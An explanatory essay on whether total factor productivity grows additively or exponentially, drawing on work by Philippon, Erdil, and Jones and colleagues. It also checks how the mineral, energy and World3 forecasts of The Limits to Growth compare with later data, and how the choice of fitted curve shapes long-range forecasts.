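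In a second American dataset, which covers only businesses, TFP rises linearly if it includes the benefits of schooling. Without them, the yearly gains seem to shrink slightly, though the decline is too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the steady gain may therefore come from rising education, which can't continue indefinitely.

The straight line also fits only within long periods. Philippon finds that the yearly gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and he links these rare changes to technologies with many uses, such as steam power and electricity.

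### Erdil's reply

The researcher Ege Erdil made several objections in a comment on *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, Jason Crawford's post about the paper. He thought the post-war record was too short to distinguish linear from exponential growth. He expected the fast-growing Asian economies in Philippon's sample to slow down as they caught up with richer countries, whatever the shape of growth at the technological frontier. He also called TFP a dubious measure because it depends on a crude equation for output.

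Erdil's most important early objection was that comparing a bent line with an exponential over the long record was unfair, because a line with one bend has four adjustable numbers and an exponential has only two. He simulated 133 years of exponential growth, at 0.7% a year with random variation of 1.1%, and found that the bent line consistently fitted the results better than an exponential did.

He then complained that Philippon had reported forecast errors but no likelihoods. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. The ratio of two models' likelihoods, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the data should change the odds between them. If the additive model made the data 50 times as probable as the exponential model did, the odds favoring the additive model should rise 50-fold.

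Erdil calculated the ratio for American TFP since 1954 and got about 50 in favour of the additive model. That is strong evidence, but he traced nearly all of it to shrinking percentage swings in TFP rather than to the trend. In the exponential model, random shocks are a fixed percentage of TFP, whereas in the additive model they have a fixed absolute size and so shrink in percentage terms as TFP rises. Percentage swings in productivity did shrink after 1954, along with those in the rest of the economy, a change economists call the Great Moderation.

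To remove this advantage, Erdil gave both models an extra parameter that let the shocks grow or shrink steadily over time. The ratio fell to about 1.56. The table shows how each ratio changes a reader's belief in additive growth.

| Belief in additive growth beforehand | After a ratio of 50 | After a ratio of 1.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 61% |
| 10% | 85% | 15% |

Philippon counts the steadier shocks as a success for the additive model, since it explains the falling volatility without an extra assumption. That is fair when judging which equation better describes the whole series. But a forecast of the level of technology in 2060 depends on the trend, where Erdil's second ratio favors neither model by much.

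For the period from the 1200s to 1954, Erdil used Philippon's stand-in for British TFP, which is income per head raised to the power 2/3. Philippon's bent line has 11 parameters here: three dates for the bends, four growth rates and four levels of volatility. Erdil gave the exponential model the same 11 and started the search for the best fit from Philippon's dates. This time the ratio was 3,742 in favour of the exponential.

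Erdil warned readers not to take that figure literally. His software had trouble searching for the best dates, and a failed search or a programming mistake is the more likely explanation for a ratio that large. He also disliked using income as a substitute for TFP. He concluded only that the long record did not seem to support the additive model. Even if the figure were right, it wouldn't establish constant percentage growth, because his exponential model allowed the growth rate to change three times.

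Forecast errors have one advantage over likelihoods in this dispute, because the error in a forecast of the level doesn't depend on the size of the shocks assumed in the model. Falling volatility therefore can't explain why the exponential forecasts were too high. But the errors alone don't show how easily they could have arisen by chance.

A revised version of *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) simulated 5,000 economies whose total factor productivity grew exponentially for 73 years, with the same average growth and volatility as in the United States. In a quarter of them, additive forecasts were still slightly more accurate than exponential ones. Their advantage was as large as in the American data in only about 2% of the simulations, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down. This is decent evidence against a constant percentage growth rate since 1947, but weaker evidence against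 a rate that drifts, because each simulated economy's underlying rate was constant.

### How long it takes to tell the curves apart

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, begin with a rough estimate of how much data a test needs. (The lead author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones, who studied φ.) Suppose TFP starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate g. After t years it is e^(gt) if growth is exponential and 1 + gt if growth is additive. If measurements have a typical error of σ, the curves are clearly apart when the gap between them reaches 2σ:

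e^(gt) − 1 − gt ≥ 2σ

While gt is small, the left side is close to (gt)²/2, which gives

t ≥ √(4σ)/g

With growth of 2% a year and noise of 1%, dividing the square root of 0.04 by 0.02 gives ten years. By then the exponential has reached 1.221 and the straight line 1.200.

The wait is far longer with real data, as the three economists partly acknowledge. Their estimate assumes that the starting growth rate is known exactly and that each year's error disappears the next year. But shocks to productivity tend to last. If a fixed-size shock permanently shifts the level every year, the uncertainty after t years is σ√t rather than σ, which lengthens the wait. The second row below uses Philippon's average for American TFP since 1947, and the third uses Erdil's figures since 1955.

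| Growth rate | Yearly noise | Wait if errors disappear | Wait if shocks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.36% | 1.22% | 16 years | 37 years |
| 0.7% | 1.1% | 29 years | 82 years |

The last row supports Erdil's claim that the record since 1955 is too short. The row above it suggests that the post-war record is just about long enough if the growth rate is known at the start. In practice, an economist has to estimate the rate from the same noisy data, and the rate may change.

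### The Bayesian test

Jones and colleagues let the trend change in both of their models. In the additive model,

A(t) = A(t − 1) + b(t) + shock

and in the exponential model,

A(t) = A(t − 1)·(1 + g(t))·e^(shock)

The yearly gain b and the growth rate g each drift up or down a little every year. The exponential model can therefore adapt to a slowdown, but it can't forecast one because it always projects growth at the current percentage rate.

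For each year from 1900 on, they estimated b and g from earlier data only and calculated each model's probability distribution for TFP ten years later. A model's score for each forecast was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. They added up each model's scores and subtracted the exponential total from the additive total to get D. On its own, e^D would work like Erdil's likelihood ratio.

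They started with a probability of 0.9 for the exponential model, or odds of nine to one against additive growth. They also softened the evidence, because the usual calculation assumes that one of the two models is exactly true and reacts too strongly to a few unusual years. Their odds on additive growth are

(1/9) × e^(D/4)

For the additive model to reach a probability of 95%, D has to be about 21. Without the softening, 5 would be enough.

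The probability of additive growth stayed near its starting value of 0.1 until about the 1970s. It then rose towards 1, dipped briefly in the 2000s, when productivity had been growing faster, and was close to 1 again by 2022. In a simpler comparison of ten-year forecasts, the typical error was 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential model, on a scale where TFP in 1890 equals 1.

Additive growth is less certain than "close to 1" suggests, because the test counts much of the same evidence repeatedly. Forecasts made in 1990 and 1991 cover nine of the same years, so if the first is too high, the second probably is too. Dividing D by four reduces this problem but may not remove it. If the right divisor were ten, a D of 21 would raise the probability of additive growth from 10% to only about 48%.

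The appendix tests Erdil's objection, though the paper doesn't mention him. In both models, it lets the size of the shocks change three times over the record, and the probability of additive growth still ends close to 1. This answers the objection well for the record since 1890. But Erdil's calculation used only data since 1954 and scored how well each model predicted the next year rather than the next decade, so the appendix doesn't overturn his ratio of 1.56 for the post-war years alone.

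Jones and colleagues also reran the test on data for 1909 to 1949, the years Robert Solow used in 1957 when he first calculated American TFP. The probabilities barely moved from their starting values. Productivity gains had become larger around 1930, and a line that bends upwards looks much like an exponential. In another version of the test, the evidence for the exponential was strongest around 1950. Solow therefore had no good reason from his data to reject the exponential, and economists who adopted it from him had seen no test that confirmed it.

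The three economists also drew support from professional forecasts of American productivity. Since 1992, private forecasters' ten-year predictions have been close to the additive model's, while those of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers were more optimistic from 2017 to 2021. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because at 1% growth an exponential and a straight line differ by only half a per cent after ten years. The forecasters may instead have lowered their percentage rates faster than the statistical model did.

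### Other countries

The same test covers 23 countries from 1950 to 2022. In 22 of them, the additive model made smaller errors ten years ahead, ranging from about a quarter of the exponential model's errors in New Zealand to about four-fifths in Japan. According to the text, the exception is Ireland, where gross domestic product (GDP) differs greatly from the income that residents receive. In the appendix table, however, the one ratio that doesn't favor the additive model appears beside Greece, which is listed next to Ireland, so the two rows were probably mixed up.

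The result in 22 out of 23 countries is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the countries are not independent tests. They share much of their technology, and most were catching up with the United States in the 1950s and 1960s. Catch-up growth slows as the gap closes, so a country's percentage growth falls even if the frontier is advancing exponentially. Erdil's point about Asia also applies to much of post-war Europe.

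Taiwan's TFP rose in a very straight line during its decades of rapid growth, and South Korea's did nearly the same. China's TFP stagnated until around 1980, then rose strongly and sped up somewhat between 2000 and 2010. The test can't distinguish linear from exponential growth in China's data or in Solow's US data, because in both cases the yearly gains jump in the middle of the period.

The February 2026 draft claimed strong evidence for additive growth "across countries and time periods". Jones and colleagues published a more cautious version in July through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Its summary limits the main claim to the United States, describes growth there as "conditionally additive", and treats the international series as consistent with the additive model.

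### A straight line needs a mechanism too

The additive model is also a curve fitted to past data, so extrapolating it needs as much justification as extrapolating an exponential. Philippon's justification is that "new ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it." He accepts the common point that inventions make later inventions easier, as a microscope helps medical researchers find new drugs, but argues that this benefit ends with better health. For growth to be exponential, the drugs would have to help someone build better microscopes, and so on without end.

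Philippon also considers what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. The exponential model implies that American TFP would now be 58% higher and output per hour twice as high, while the additive model implies that TFP would be 10% higher. Philippon finds the exponential result wildly implausible. It does sound extreme, but it can't be tested by observation.

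In *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, a New York Times column, the economist David Weil sees no reason to expect a fixed amount of progress each year, since progress depends on how hard the science is and how much research people do. He also objects that an inventor next year will work in a better laboratory because of this year's inventions.

Weil's second objection is harder to answer. Philippon concludes that φ is about zero, which would make each researcher's yearly contribution constant. But the number of researchers has grown enormously, so the total yearly gain should have grown too. For the gains to have stayed constant, research must have become harder at exactly the rate that the number of researchers grew.

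Philippon acknowledges the problem and mentions one way to derive additive growth, the random-draw model of research, which produces constant gains when very good techniques are rare enough. But the model requires research to grow exponentially, and with no growth in research the gains would shrink. The straight line since the 1930s may therefore last only as long as the growth in the number of researchers.

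### Why output per hour can still curve upwards

Additive TFP does not make living standards rise along a straight line. Better technology makes machines more profitable, so firms install more of them, and output per hour benefits from both. In the standard growth model, firms add capital until K/L has risen in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). Since output per hour is A·(K/L)^α, it rises in the same proportion:

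Y/L ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0.3, the exponent is about 1.43. The table applies this exponent to Philippon's post-war line, with TFP and output per hour both set to 1 in 1947.

| Years after 1947 | TFP | Output per hour | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.5% |
| 41 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.75% |
| 82 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.2% |

Output per hour rises by 1.7 in the first 41 years and by 2.1 in the next 41. The gains keep growing while the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. An exponential that matched the first 41 years would have reached 7.2 by the end of the 82 years.

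A rising curve of income is poor evidence for exponential growth. Philippon shows that a quadratic, whose yearly gains grow by a fixed amount, fits American GDP per head since 1890 slightly better than an exponential does. The exponential misses the last years of the record by about $8,000 per person, or 13%. This error is hard to see on the logarithmic charts that textbooks often print.

Linear TFP growth allows incomes to rise without limit and by growing amounts, which should reassure anyone worried about stagnation. But the percentage growth rate falls over time, so a government that expects 2% growth to shrink its debt relative to national income, for example, would find the debt harder to carry every decade.

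### Income per head in mature economies

Economists sceptical of growth have run a similar test on income. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2018) studied GDP per head in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013 in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, which lists "degrowth" among its keywords. They classed growth in 11 countries as roughly linear. Five had exponential growth below the 2–3% a year that policymakers regard as normal, and two had exponential growth above that range.

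In their 2016 preprint, Lange and colleagues chose between exponential and additive growth by estimating how fast the yearly increases themselves grow. In exponential growth, the increases grow by a constant percentage, and in additive growth that percentage is zero. For each country, they tried 50 values between 0% and 6% and kept the one that best explained the year-to-year changes, after allowing for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. The best value was zero for the United States, France and nine other countries. It was 0.25% for Sweden and Britain, which is almost linear growth. For Italy, the best fit combined a value of 6% with falling income, so they gave that result little weight.

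The results depend heavily on the financial crisis. When the preprint's data end in 2007, only four of the 18 countries still come out as linear: Canada, France, Italy and Portugal. The best value for Britain rises from 0.25% to 3.2%, for Finland from zero to 2.8%, and for the United States from zero to 0.7%. The method gives large shocks a lot of weight, and the 2008–2009 recession was the largest shock in the period. Starting in 1970 instead of 1960 makes much less difference.

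Neither end date is clearly fairer. Leaving out the crisis ignores a loss of income that most countries never made up, but including it lets one event at the end of a 54-year record determine the shape of the whole curve. Lange and colleagues found no clear evidence for either shape in rich countries in general, and concluded only that constant gains might be closer to the truth for some of them.

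Their finding also does not fit easily with Philippon's. If TFP rises in a straight line and firms keep adding capital, income per head should curve upwards, unless people work fewer hours. Average working hours have fallen in much of Europe, which could explain some of the difference. But where income per head has risen roughly in a straight line and hours per person have stayed roughly flat, TFP's annual gains must have shrunk.

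Linear growth would also undermine the critics' calculations. Lange and colleagues point out that estimates of how much cleaner production must become usually assume exponential growth in output. If output instead rose each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2% of its starting level, the improvement needed over a century would be less than half as large as under 2% exponential growth.

Tests on longer records disagree about linear growth but give little support to constant percentage growth. *Real GDP per capita since 1870* (2012) concludes that income per head grows linearly in the long run, but only by treating the years before 1940 separately from those after 1950. It also suggests that the older figures may be partly an artefact of how historians reconstructed them. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, looked for lasting changes in growth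 rates over more than 139 years and found evidence against a constant rate. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, found that most countries grew fairly steadily for decades, had a sudden fall in GDP, and then grew at roughly double their earlier rate.

The best evidence for exponential growth comes from the United States. In one of his 1995 papers, Charles Jones fitted an exponential to American GDP per head from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The projection was off by only about 5%, despite the Depression and the Second World War. Anyone who argues that American growth is additive has to explain why it was so accurate.

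### The jump around 1930

Philippon's explanation is that the yearly gains increased around 1930, when American factories and homes were adopting electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale. His statistical test dates the break to 1933, though he thinks it could have come at any time between the late 1920s and the start of the Second World War. The table gives his estimates, with each country's TFP in 1890 set at 1. The British figures are based on income per head.

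| Period | Yearly gain | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.0014 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.0058 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 0.017 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 0.057 | 3.3% | under 1% |

The last gain, 0.057 a year, looks too small. Starting from 1.75 in 1933, 86 years of such gains would bring TFP to about 6.7, but Philippon's own figure for 2019 is about 8. He trimmed the extreme wartime years from the data, which may explain the gap. The 2026 paper estimates annual gains of around 0.07, which would bring TFP to about 8.

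The percentage growth rate falls within each period, and each jump raises it again. Viewed as a whole, the record looks close to exponential. American total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 1890 to 1933 and 1.8% a year from 1933 to 2019.

Linear growth within each century could add up to exponential growth over many centuries. Suppose that once every 100 years a new technology resets the yearly gain in TFP to 2% of TFP's level at that time, and that the gain then stays fixed until the next reset. TFP triples every century, from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27. It grows by an average of 1.1% a year for as long as the resets continue, although its percentage growth rate falls between resets.

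Philippon proposes a model of this kind, in which a reset has a 0.5% to 1% chance of happening each year. The new gain after a reset is proportional to the level at that moment, so the resets bring back the proportionality that defines exponential growth. That proportionality would need a mechanism too. Philippon suggests that a technology as widely useful as electricity improves a large share of everything people already know how to do, so its effect grows with the existing stock of knowledge. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the new gain should be the same share of the old level each time. In his estimates, the share rose from 0.35% in 1650 to 3.3% in 1933.

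Which curve a forecaster should have used also depends on the jumps. Extending the American record from 1890 to 1933 in a straight line to 2019 would have predicted a level of 3.2, which is 60% below the actual 8. Extending it as an exponential would have predicted 5.4, a third too low. For a forecast made fifty years after 1933, with no new jump ahead, the straight line was the better choice.

Crawford accepts the evidence for additive growth in recent decades but finds the account of the jumps incomplete. On The Roots of Progress, he points out that growth over the very long run seems to have been faster than exponential, as hyperbolic fits to population also suggest. If so, the jumps should have become bigger and more frequent, but a fixed yearly chance implies that they are no more frequent now than in 1650. He also asks why computers haven't produced a jump. Philippon speculates that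 their effect in the late 1980s may only have offset the fading effect of electricity. He told The New York Times that the open question was whether artificial intelligence would bring the next jump.

It is also doubtful that the first of the three jumps reflects a change in technology. Philippon has no data on British working hours before about 1770, and people in the countryside were taking up spinning and weaving at home from about 1650, so income may have risen partly because they worked more. That leaves two well-supported jumps for estimating how often jumps occur and how large they are.

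## How extrapolated resource use turned out, and why fitted exponentials mislead

The mineral forecasts of 1972 are easier to check than claims about productivity. *The Limits to Growth* gave a projected growth rate and a known stock for each of 19 minerals and fuels, which can now be compared with more than half a century of mining.

### Four minerals since 1970

The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes yearly data sheets on output and reserves. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts world mine output in 2025 at 23 million tonnes and reserves at 980 million. *Gold* (Sheaffer, 2026) lists 3,300 tonnes mined and 66,000 tonnes in reserve. *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026) puts smelter output at 74 million tonnes. *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, 2026) puts reserves of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at 29 billion tonnes, and about four tonnes of bauxite yield one tonne of metal.

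The starting figures are less uniform. USGS's *U.S. Statistics for copper* switches from smelter output to mine output around 1970, so the copper comparison starts in 1971, at 5.9 million tonnes. USGS's *Gold Statistics* gives 1,480 tonnes for 1970. The book's reserves and static index for aluminium imply world use of about 11.7 million tons a year. USGS's *Chromium Statistics* (2012) runs only to 2011, so the chromium row stops there for everything except reserves.

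| Mineral (million tons; gold in thousand tons) | Projected growth | Actual growth | Latest output if the projection had held | Actual output | Reserves in the 1972 book | Reserves now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4.6% | 2.5% | 67 | 23 | 308 | 980 |
| Aluminium | 6.4% | 3.4% | 355 | 74 | 1,170 | 7,250 |
| Chromium (to 2011) | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.5 | 7.2 | 775 | over 370 |
| Gold | 4.1% | 1.5% | 13.5 | 3.3 | 11 | 66 |

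For copper, aluminium and gold, the projections overshot by a factor of three to five. Even the US Bureau of Mines' low projections (3.4% for copper, 5.1% for aluminium and 3.4% for gold) were well above the actual growth rates.

Chromium output, by contrast, grew at the Bureau's high rate until 2011 and has probably grown faster since. *Chromium* (Schulte, 2026) reports 51 million tonnes of chromite ore for 2025. If 40–45% of that was chromic oxide, it held 14 to 16 million tonnes of chromium, which implies growth of nearly 4% a year since 1970. On that estimate, all four minerals fell outside the Bureau's range.

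Chromium reserves have also shrunk, to about half the 1972 figure. Miners extracted 164 million tonnes between 1970 and 2011 and perhaps nearly as much since, which would explain most of the fall. Of the four, chromium has behaved most like the fixed stock in the critics' calculations.

That doesn't mean the metal is about to run out. Schulte puts total resources, which include ore that isn't yet profitable or proven, at more than 12 billion tonnes of chromite, "sufficient to meet conceivable demand for centuries." At the 2025 rate of mining, 12 billion tonnes would last about 235 years, but if mining kept growing by 3.7% a year, they would last 61 years. Bartlett objected to this kind of statement about coal in the 1970s, and the objection still holds, because "centuries" is right only if growth slows a great deal.

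New uses can also make output grow much faster than past trends suggest. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) puts lithium output at 6,100 tons in 1994, excluding the United States, and 290,000 tons in 2025. A curve fitted to lithium output before 1994 could not have accounted for later demand from battery-powered cars.

### Why copper did not run out in 21 years

The book's exponential index put the life of copper reserves at 21 years. Both the growth rate and the reserves it assumed turned out to be wrong. The table uses the index formula to separate the two errors, starting from the book's static index of 36 years and changing one input at a time.

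| Growth in use | Reserves as in 1972 | Five times those reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (projected) | 21 years | 48 years |
| 2.5% (actual) | 26 years | 68 years |

Correcting the growth rate alone adds only five years to the 21-year figure, while enlarging the reserves adds 27. So the bigger mistake, at least for that figure, was to treat reserves as a fixed stock.

The book also made a smaller error in its starting rate of copper use. Its figures imply that people used 8.6 million tons a year, well above mine output at the time, possibly because they included recycled metal. Miners therefore took until about 2004 to extract the 308 million tons the book started with. By 2025 they had extracted roughly 700 million tons since 1971, and 980 million remained in reserve, for a total of about five and a half times the book's starting stock.

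Exploration, higher prices and cheaper methods all add to reserves, and a mining company has little reason to pay for proving ore that it won't mine for 50 years. Copper's static index is now 43 years, longer than in 1972. With today's reserves and 2.5% growth, the formula gives 29 years, but using that as a forecast would repeat the mistake of treating reserves as fixed.

Gold is an even clearer example. Its exponential index was nine years, and in the nine years from 1971 to 1979 miners extracted about 11,500 tonnes, slightly more than the known reserve. The index for five times that reserve was 29 years, and miners had extracted that much by 2001, after 31 years. The index was an almost perfect forecast of how long it would take to mine a given amount of gold, partly by luck, because the book's starting figure for gold use was too low and its growth rate too high. But the gold did not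 run out, and reserves are now six times as large as they were then.

Copper is still finite. Flanagan cites an assessment of 1.5 billion tons in identified deposits and another 3.5 billion that geologists expect to find. If output kept growing by 2.5% a year, all five billion tons would last about 75 years. The book claimed that most important minerals would be extremely costly in 100 years if demand kept growing exponentially. Those 100 years end in the 2070s, so the price record can't settle the matter yet. So far, copper's price is about the same after inflation, with American producers charging 58 cents a pound in 1970 and 490 cents in 2025.

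### "Probable lifetime"

The book's disclaimer that its figures are not predictions is about national incomes, though defenders often apply it to the book's figures in general. The wording on minerals is less careful. The chapter after *The Nature of Exponential Growth* introduces the exponential index as giving "the probable lifetime of each resource", assuming that consumption keeps growing at its current rate. Shortly afterwards, the chapter adds that real availability will depend on "factors much more complicated" than either index can express.

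Given this caveat, the book did not flatly predict that copper would run out by 1993. The column for fivefold reserves also shows that the modellers knew the stock could grow.

The word "probable" is harder to defend. The calculation assumed growth of 4.6% a year and a fixed reserve, so its result of 21 years is a probable lifetime only if both assumptions are themselves probable. The book argued for neither, and its own fivefold column implies that the fixed reserve was doubtful. "Lifetime at constant growth and present reserves" would have been an accurate and much less alarming label.

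The chapter applies the same phrase to its computer model's forecast of 125 years for chromium. The phrase is more justified there, because the model at least includes the factors that make a reserve last longer. That forecast still has 70 years to run.

### American energy use after 1973

McCarthy illustrated fitted exponentials with energy use. The United States used about 35 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) of energy in 1950 and about 75 in 1973. An exponential through those two figures grows by 3.4% a year and reaches about 400 quads in 2024. Actual use that year was about 94 quads.

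A linear projection would have been more accurate, but still far off. The country's annual energy use rose by about 1.7 quads a year between 1950 and 1973, and another 51 years at that pace would have brought it to about 164 quads.

In *On Limits to Growth*, McCarthy guessed that resource use per head would stay below three times the American level of 1973. The guess has held easily for the United States, where use per head is now roughly a fifth lower than in 1973. It is untested for the world as a whole, because the average person still uses less than a fifth of what an American used then.

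It is much clearer that the exponential failed than that McCarthy correctly explained why growth stopped. A ceiling of three times the current level was loose, so staying under it is weak evidence about the cause. McCarthy expected people to have as much energy as they wanted, but oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s, cars and furnaces became more efficient, and factories abroad now make many of the goods Americans buy. Any of these changes could have flattened the curve even if people would have used more energy at the old prices.

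### World3 and the later data

The World3 model makes a more elaborate forecast than the mineral table, and several researchers have compared it with what happened. Turner (2008) compared data for 1970–2000 with the scenarios in the 1972 book. The data agreed well with key features of the standard run, which ends in collapse, but poorly with scenarios in which people adopt technology in every area or deliberately stabilize population and industry.

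Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared newer data with four scenarios and got a different answer from Turner's. Nebel, Kling and colleagues report in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023) that her closest matches were a run with twice the resources and a run with comprehensive technology. The first still ends in collapse, while the second largely avoids it. They suggest that the results differ partly because Herrington used the 2005 version of World3 and somewhat different measures.

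Nebel and colleagues then varied 35 of the model's parameters to bring the 2005 version closer to eight data series. The improved version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, like the original standard run, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The parameters that changed most were the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect and the time it takes to develop urban and industrial land.

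This work shows that World3 can reproduce the past half-century. It is weak evidence that a collapse is coming, because nearly everything in the standard run grows until the turning point, as it also would in a world that never collapsed. If the data up to 2020 had a probability of 80% under a model with a collapse and 70% under a model without one, a reader who began at even odds should put the chance of the collapse model at 53%. One of Herrington's two best matches ends in collapse and the other avoids it, so the fit to the data can't show which will happen.

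Turner's data did not fit the stabilized scenarios, which assume that people changed course in the 1970s. This mismatch shows that the world carried on much as before. Turner's result looks stronger because the data ruled out some scenarios, but it does not show what will happen if the world continues on the same course.

Recalibrating World3 is difficult because depletion hurts industry mostly after much of the resource stock has gone. Data from the years of growth therefore contain little information about how large the stock is or how much damage its loss will do. Estimates of a population ceiling from early censuses failed for the same reason. And if each refit moves the peak a few years later, a missed date no longer counts as evidence against the model.

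A better test of World3 would check, before the turning point, whether industry is putting a rising share of its capital into extracting resources, as it does in the model. If that share has risen as much as it does in the model, the data support the part of World3 that causes the collapse, whereas a match with total population or output supports only the part that causes growth.

According to a commentary on the recalibration published on the website Resilience, the standard run has industrial output falling from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s. In 2025 world output of aluminium, chromite and gold rose and copper held steady. These figures show no sign of an industrial decline, but four materials over one year are weak evidence. The United Nations expects population to keep growing until the 2080s, so the 2030s should test the standard run's population forecast.

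Some of the model's supporters have become bolder as the date approaches. Bardi normally treats such models as qualitative illustrations, but in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025) sees the recalibrated one as closer to a prediction. Having a near date makes the forecast easier to check but doesn't make it more likely to be right. The blog that published a further calculation, Warm's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026), more cautiously described such scenarios as extrapolations from reasonable assumptions, not prophecies.

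### Errors in the growth rate, and the choice of years

The copper forecast went wrong by what looks like a small amount, 4.6% instead of 2.5%. But if a forecaster expects growth of g a year and the true rate is h, the forecast is too high after t years by a factor of

[(1 + g)/(1 + h)]^t

With the copper rates, the projection is too high by a factor of 1.2 after ten years, 2.8 after 50 and 7.6 after 100, so this factor itself grows exponentially. A forecaster who finds the projection 20% too high after a decade might reasonably blame a recession.

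The rate also depends on which years the forecaster uses. The table shows the growth rate of world gold output between two dates, and the output that rate gives when extended to 2025.

| Years used | Growth rate | Forecast for 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1970 | 0.4% | 1,850 |
| 1945–1970 | 2.7% | 6,400 |
| 1970–1980 | −1.9% | 510 |
| 1980–2000 | 3.8% | 6,600 |

Actual gold output was 3,300 tonnes. Moving the starting year from 1940 to 1945 more than triples the forecast, because gold mining had shrunk during the war. Neither starting year is dishonest, but a forecaster who reports only one of these rates doesn't show readers how much the forecast depends on that choice.

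Using every year instead of just two reduces this problem but does not remove it, since the forecaster must still decide where the record begins. The forecaster must also decide how to measure the curve's errors. The usual method, least squares, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors, which can be differences in the level or in its logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% miss counts the same in every year. In levels, a 10% miss on six million tonnes counts far more than one on 1.6 million, so the latest and largest figures dominate the fit.

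World copper output was 1.61 million tonnes in 1930, 2.51 million in 1950 and 6.57 million in 1970. Fitting an exponential to the logarithms of these three figures gives growth of 3.6% a year and a forecast of 42 million tonnes for 2025. Fitting the same type of curve to the tonnages themselves gives growth of 4.2% a year and a forecast of 64 million tonnes, about 50% higher. If copper output had been growing exponentially with small random errors, the two methods would have given nearly the same forecast, so a large gap between them suggests that the curve has the wrong shape.

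### When the best fit gives the worst forecast

A forecaster in 1970 had good reason to fit an exponential to copper output, which had grown by 4.9% a year since 1950. The Bureau's 4.6% was slightly below that rate. The next table shows three of the earlier curves, each passing through the figures for 1950 and 1970.

| Curve | 1960 (million tonnes) | 1999 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4.5 | 12.5 | 18 |
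| Slower than exponential (p = 1/2) | 4.3 | 15.9 | 28 |
| Exponential | 4.1 | 26.5 | 93 |
| Actual output | 4.2 | 12.6 | 23 |

The exponential fits the 20 years of data well, coming within 4% of actual output in 1955, 1960 and 1965, while the straight line is 8% to 14% too high. Yet by 1999 the straight line was almost exactly right and the exponential was more than twice the true figure. The curves differ by only about a tenth in 1960 but by a factor of five in 2025, so a slightly better fit to the early data is very weak evidence that a curve will predict later output.

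Statisticians attach error bands to forecasts to warn of this kind of thing. For an exponential whose yearly growth varies randomly around a constant average, the uncertainty in the logarithm of the forecast is

σ√(H + H²/T)

Here σ is the typical yearly variation in growth, T the number of years of data and H the number of years ahead. Inside the root, the H term comes from future shocks and the H²/T term from uncertainty about the average growth rate. The H²/T term is the larger of the two when the forecast covers more years than the data.

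For copper from 1950 to 1970, σ was about 4.5%. With T = 20 and H = 55, the formula gives 0.65, and the 95% band for 2025 runs from 26 million to 330 million tonnes. The band is so wide that it is nearly useless, yet the actual figure of 23 million is still below it. Leaving out the uncertainty in the rate would have narrowed the band to between 48 million and 178 million.

The outcome fell outside the band because the band was calculated on the assumption that growth is exponential. Its width accounts for random variation and for error in the estimated growth rate, but not for the possibility that the rate isn't constant. Most published bands likewise leave out uncertainty about which curve to choose. This omission hardly matters in a forecast over a few years, but over 55 years it can matter more than all the uncertainty the band includes.

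### What a forecaster can do instead

It helps to first write down why the quantity should grow and what would stop it. Suppose a forecaster in 1970 expected copper use to grow because telephone and power networks were expanding. That reason fails if the networks can use something else. Flanagan lists optical fibre as a substitute for copper in telecommunications and aluminium as a substitute in power cables. Schulte reports that nothing can replace chromium in stainless steel, its main use. Asking about substitutes would have given the forecaster some reason to trust the chromium rate more than the copper rate, but no reason to expect that the chromium rate would be too low.

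Forecasters should then test rival curves on years left out of the fit, much as economists tested additive against exponential productivity growth. For copper, someone in 1970 could have drawn each curve through 1950 and 1960 only and used it to predict 1970. The exponential's prediction would have been 7% too high, the straight line's 10% too low, and the middle curve's 3% too low. This test favours the middle curve, whereas the fit to the whole 20 years favoured the exponential. The test is the more useful guide, because the middle curve's forecast for 2025 was about 20% too high, far closer than the exponential's.

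One held-back decade is still thin evidence, and errors of 3%, 7% and 10% are too close together to rule out any of the curves. A forecast made in 1970 should therefore have given the range across all three, from 18 to 93 million tonnes in 2025, with the reasons for expecting one end or the other. Even that range is too narrow if output might peak and decline, or if a new use might raise demand for copper as batteries did for lithium. A planner would probably have found the range frustrating, but it contains the 23 million tonnes that miners produced, and it would have shown that the choice of curve mattered more than a more precise growth rate.
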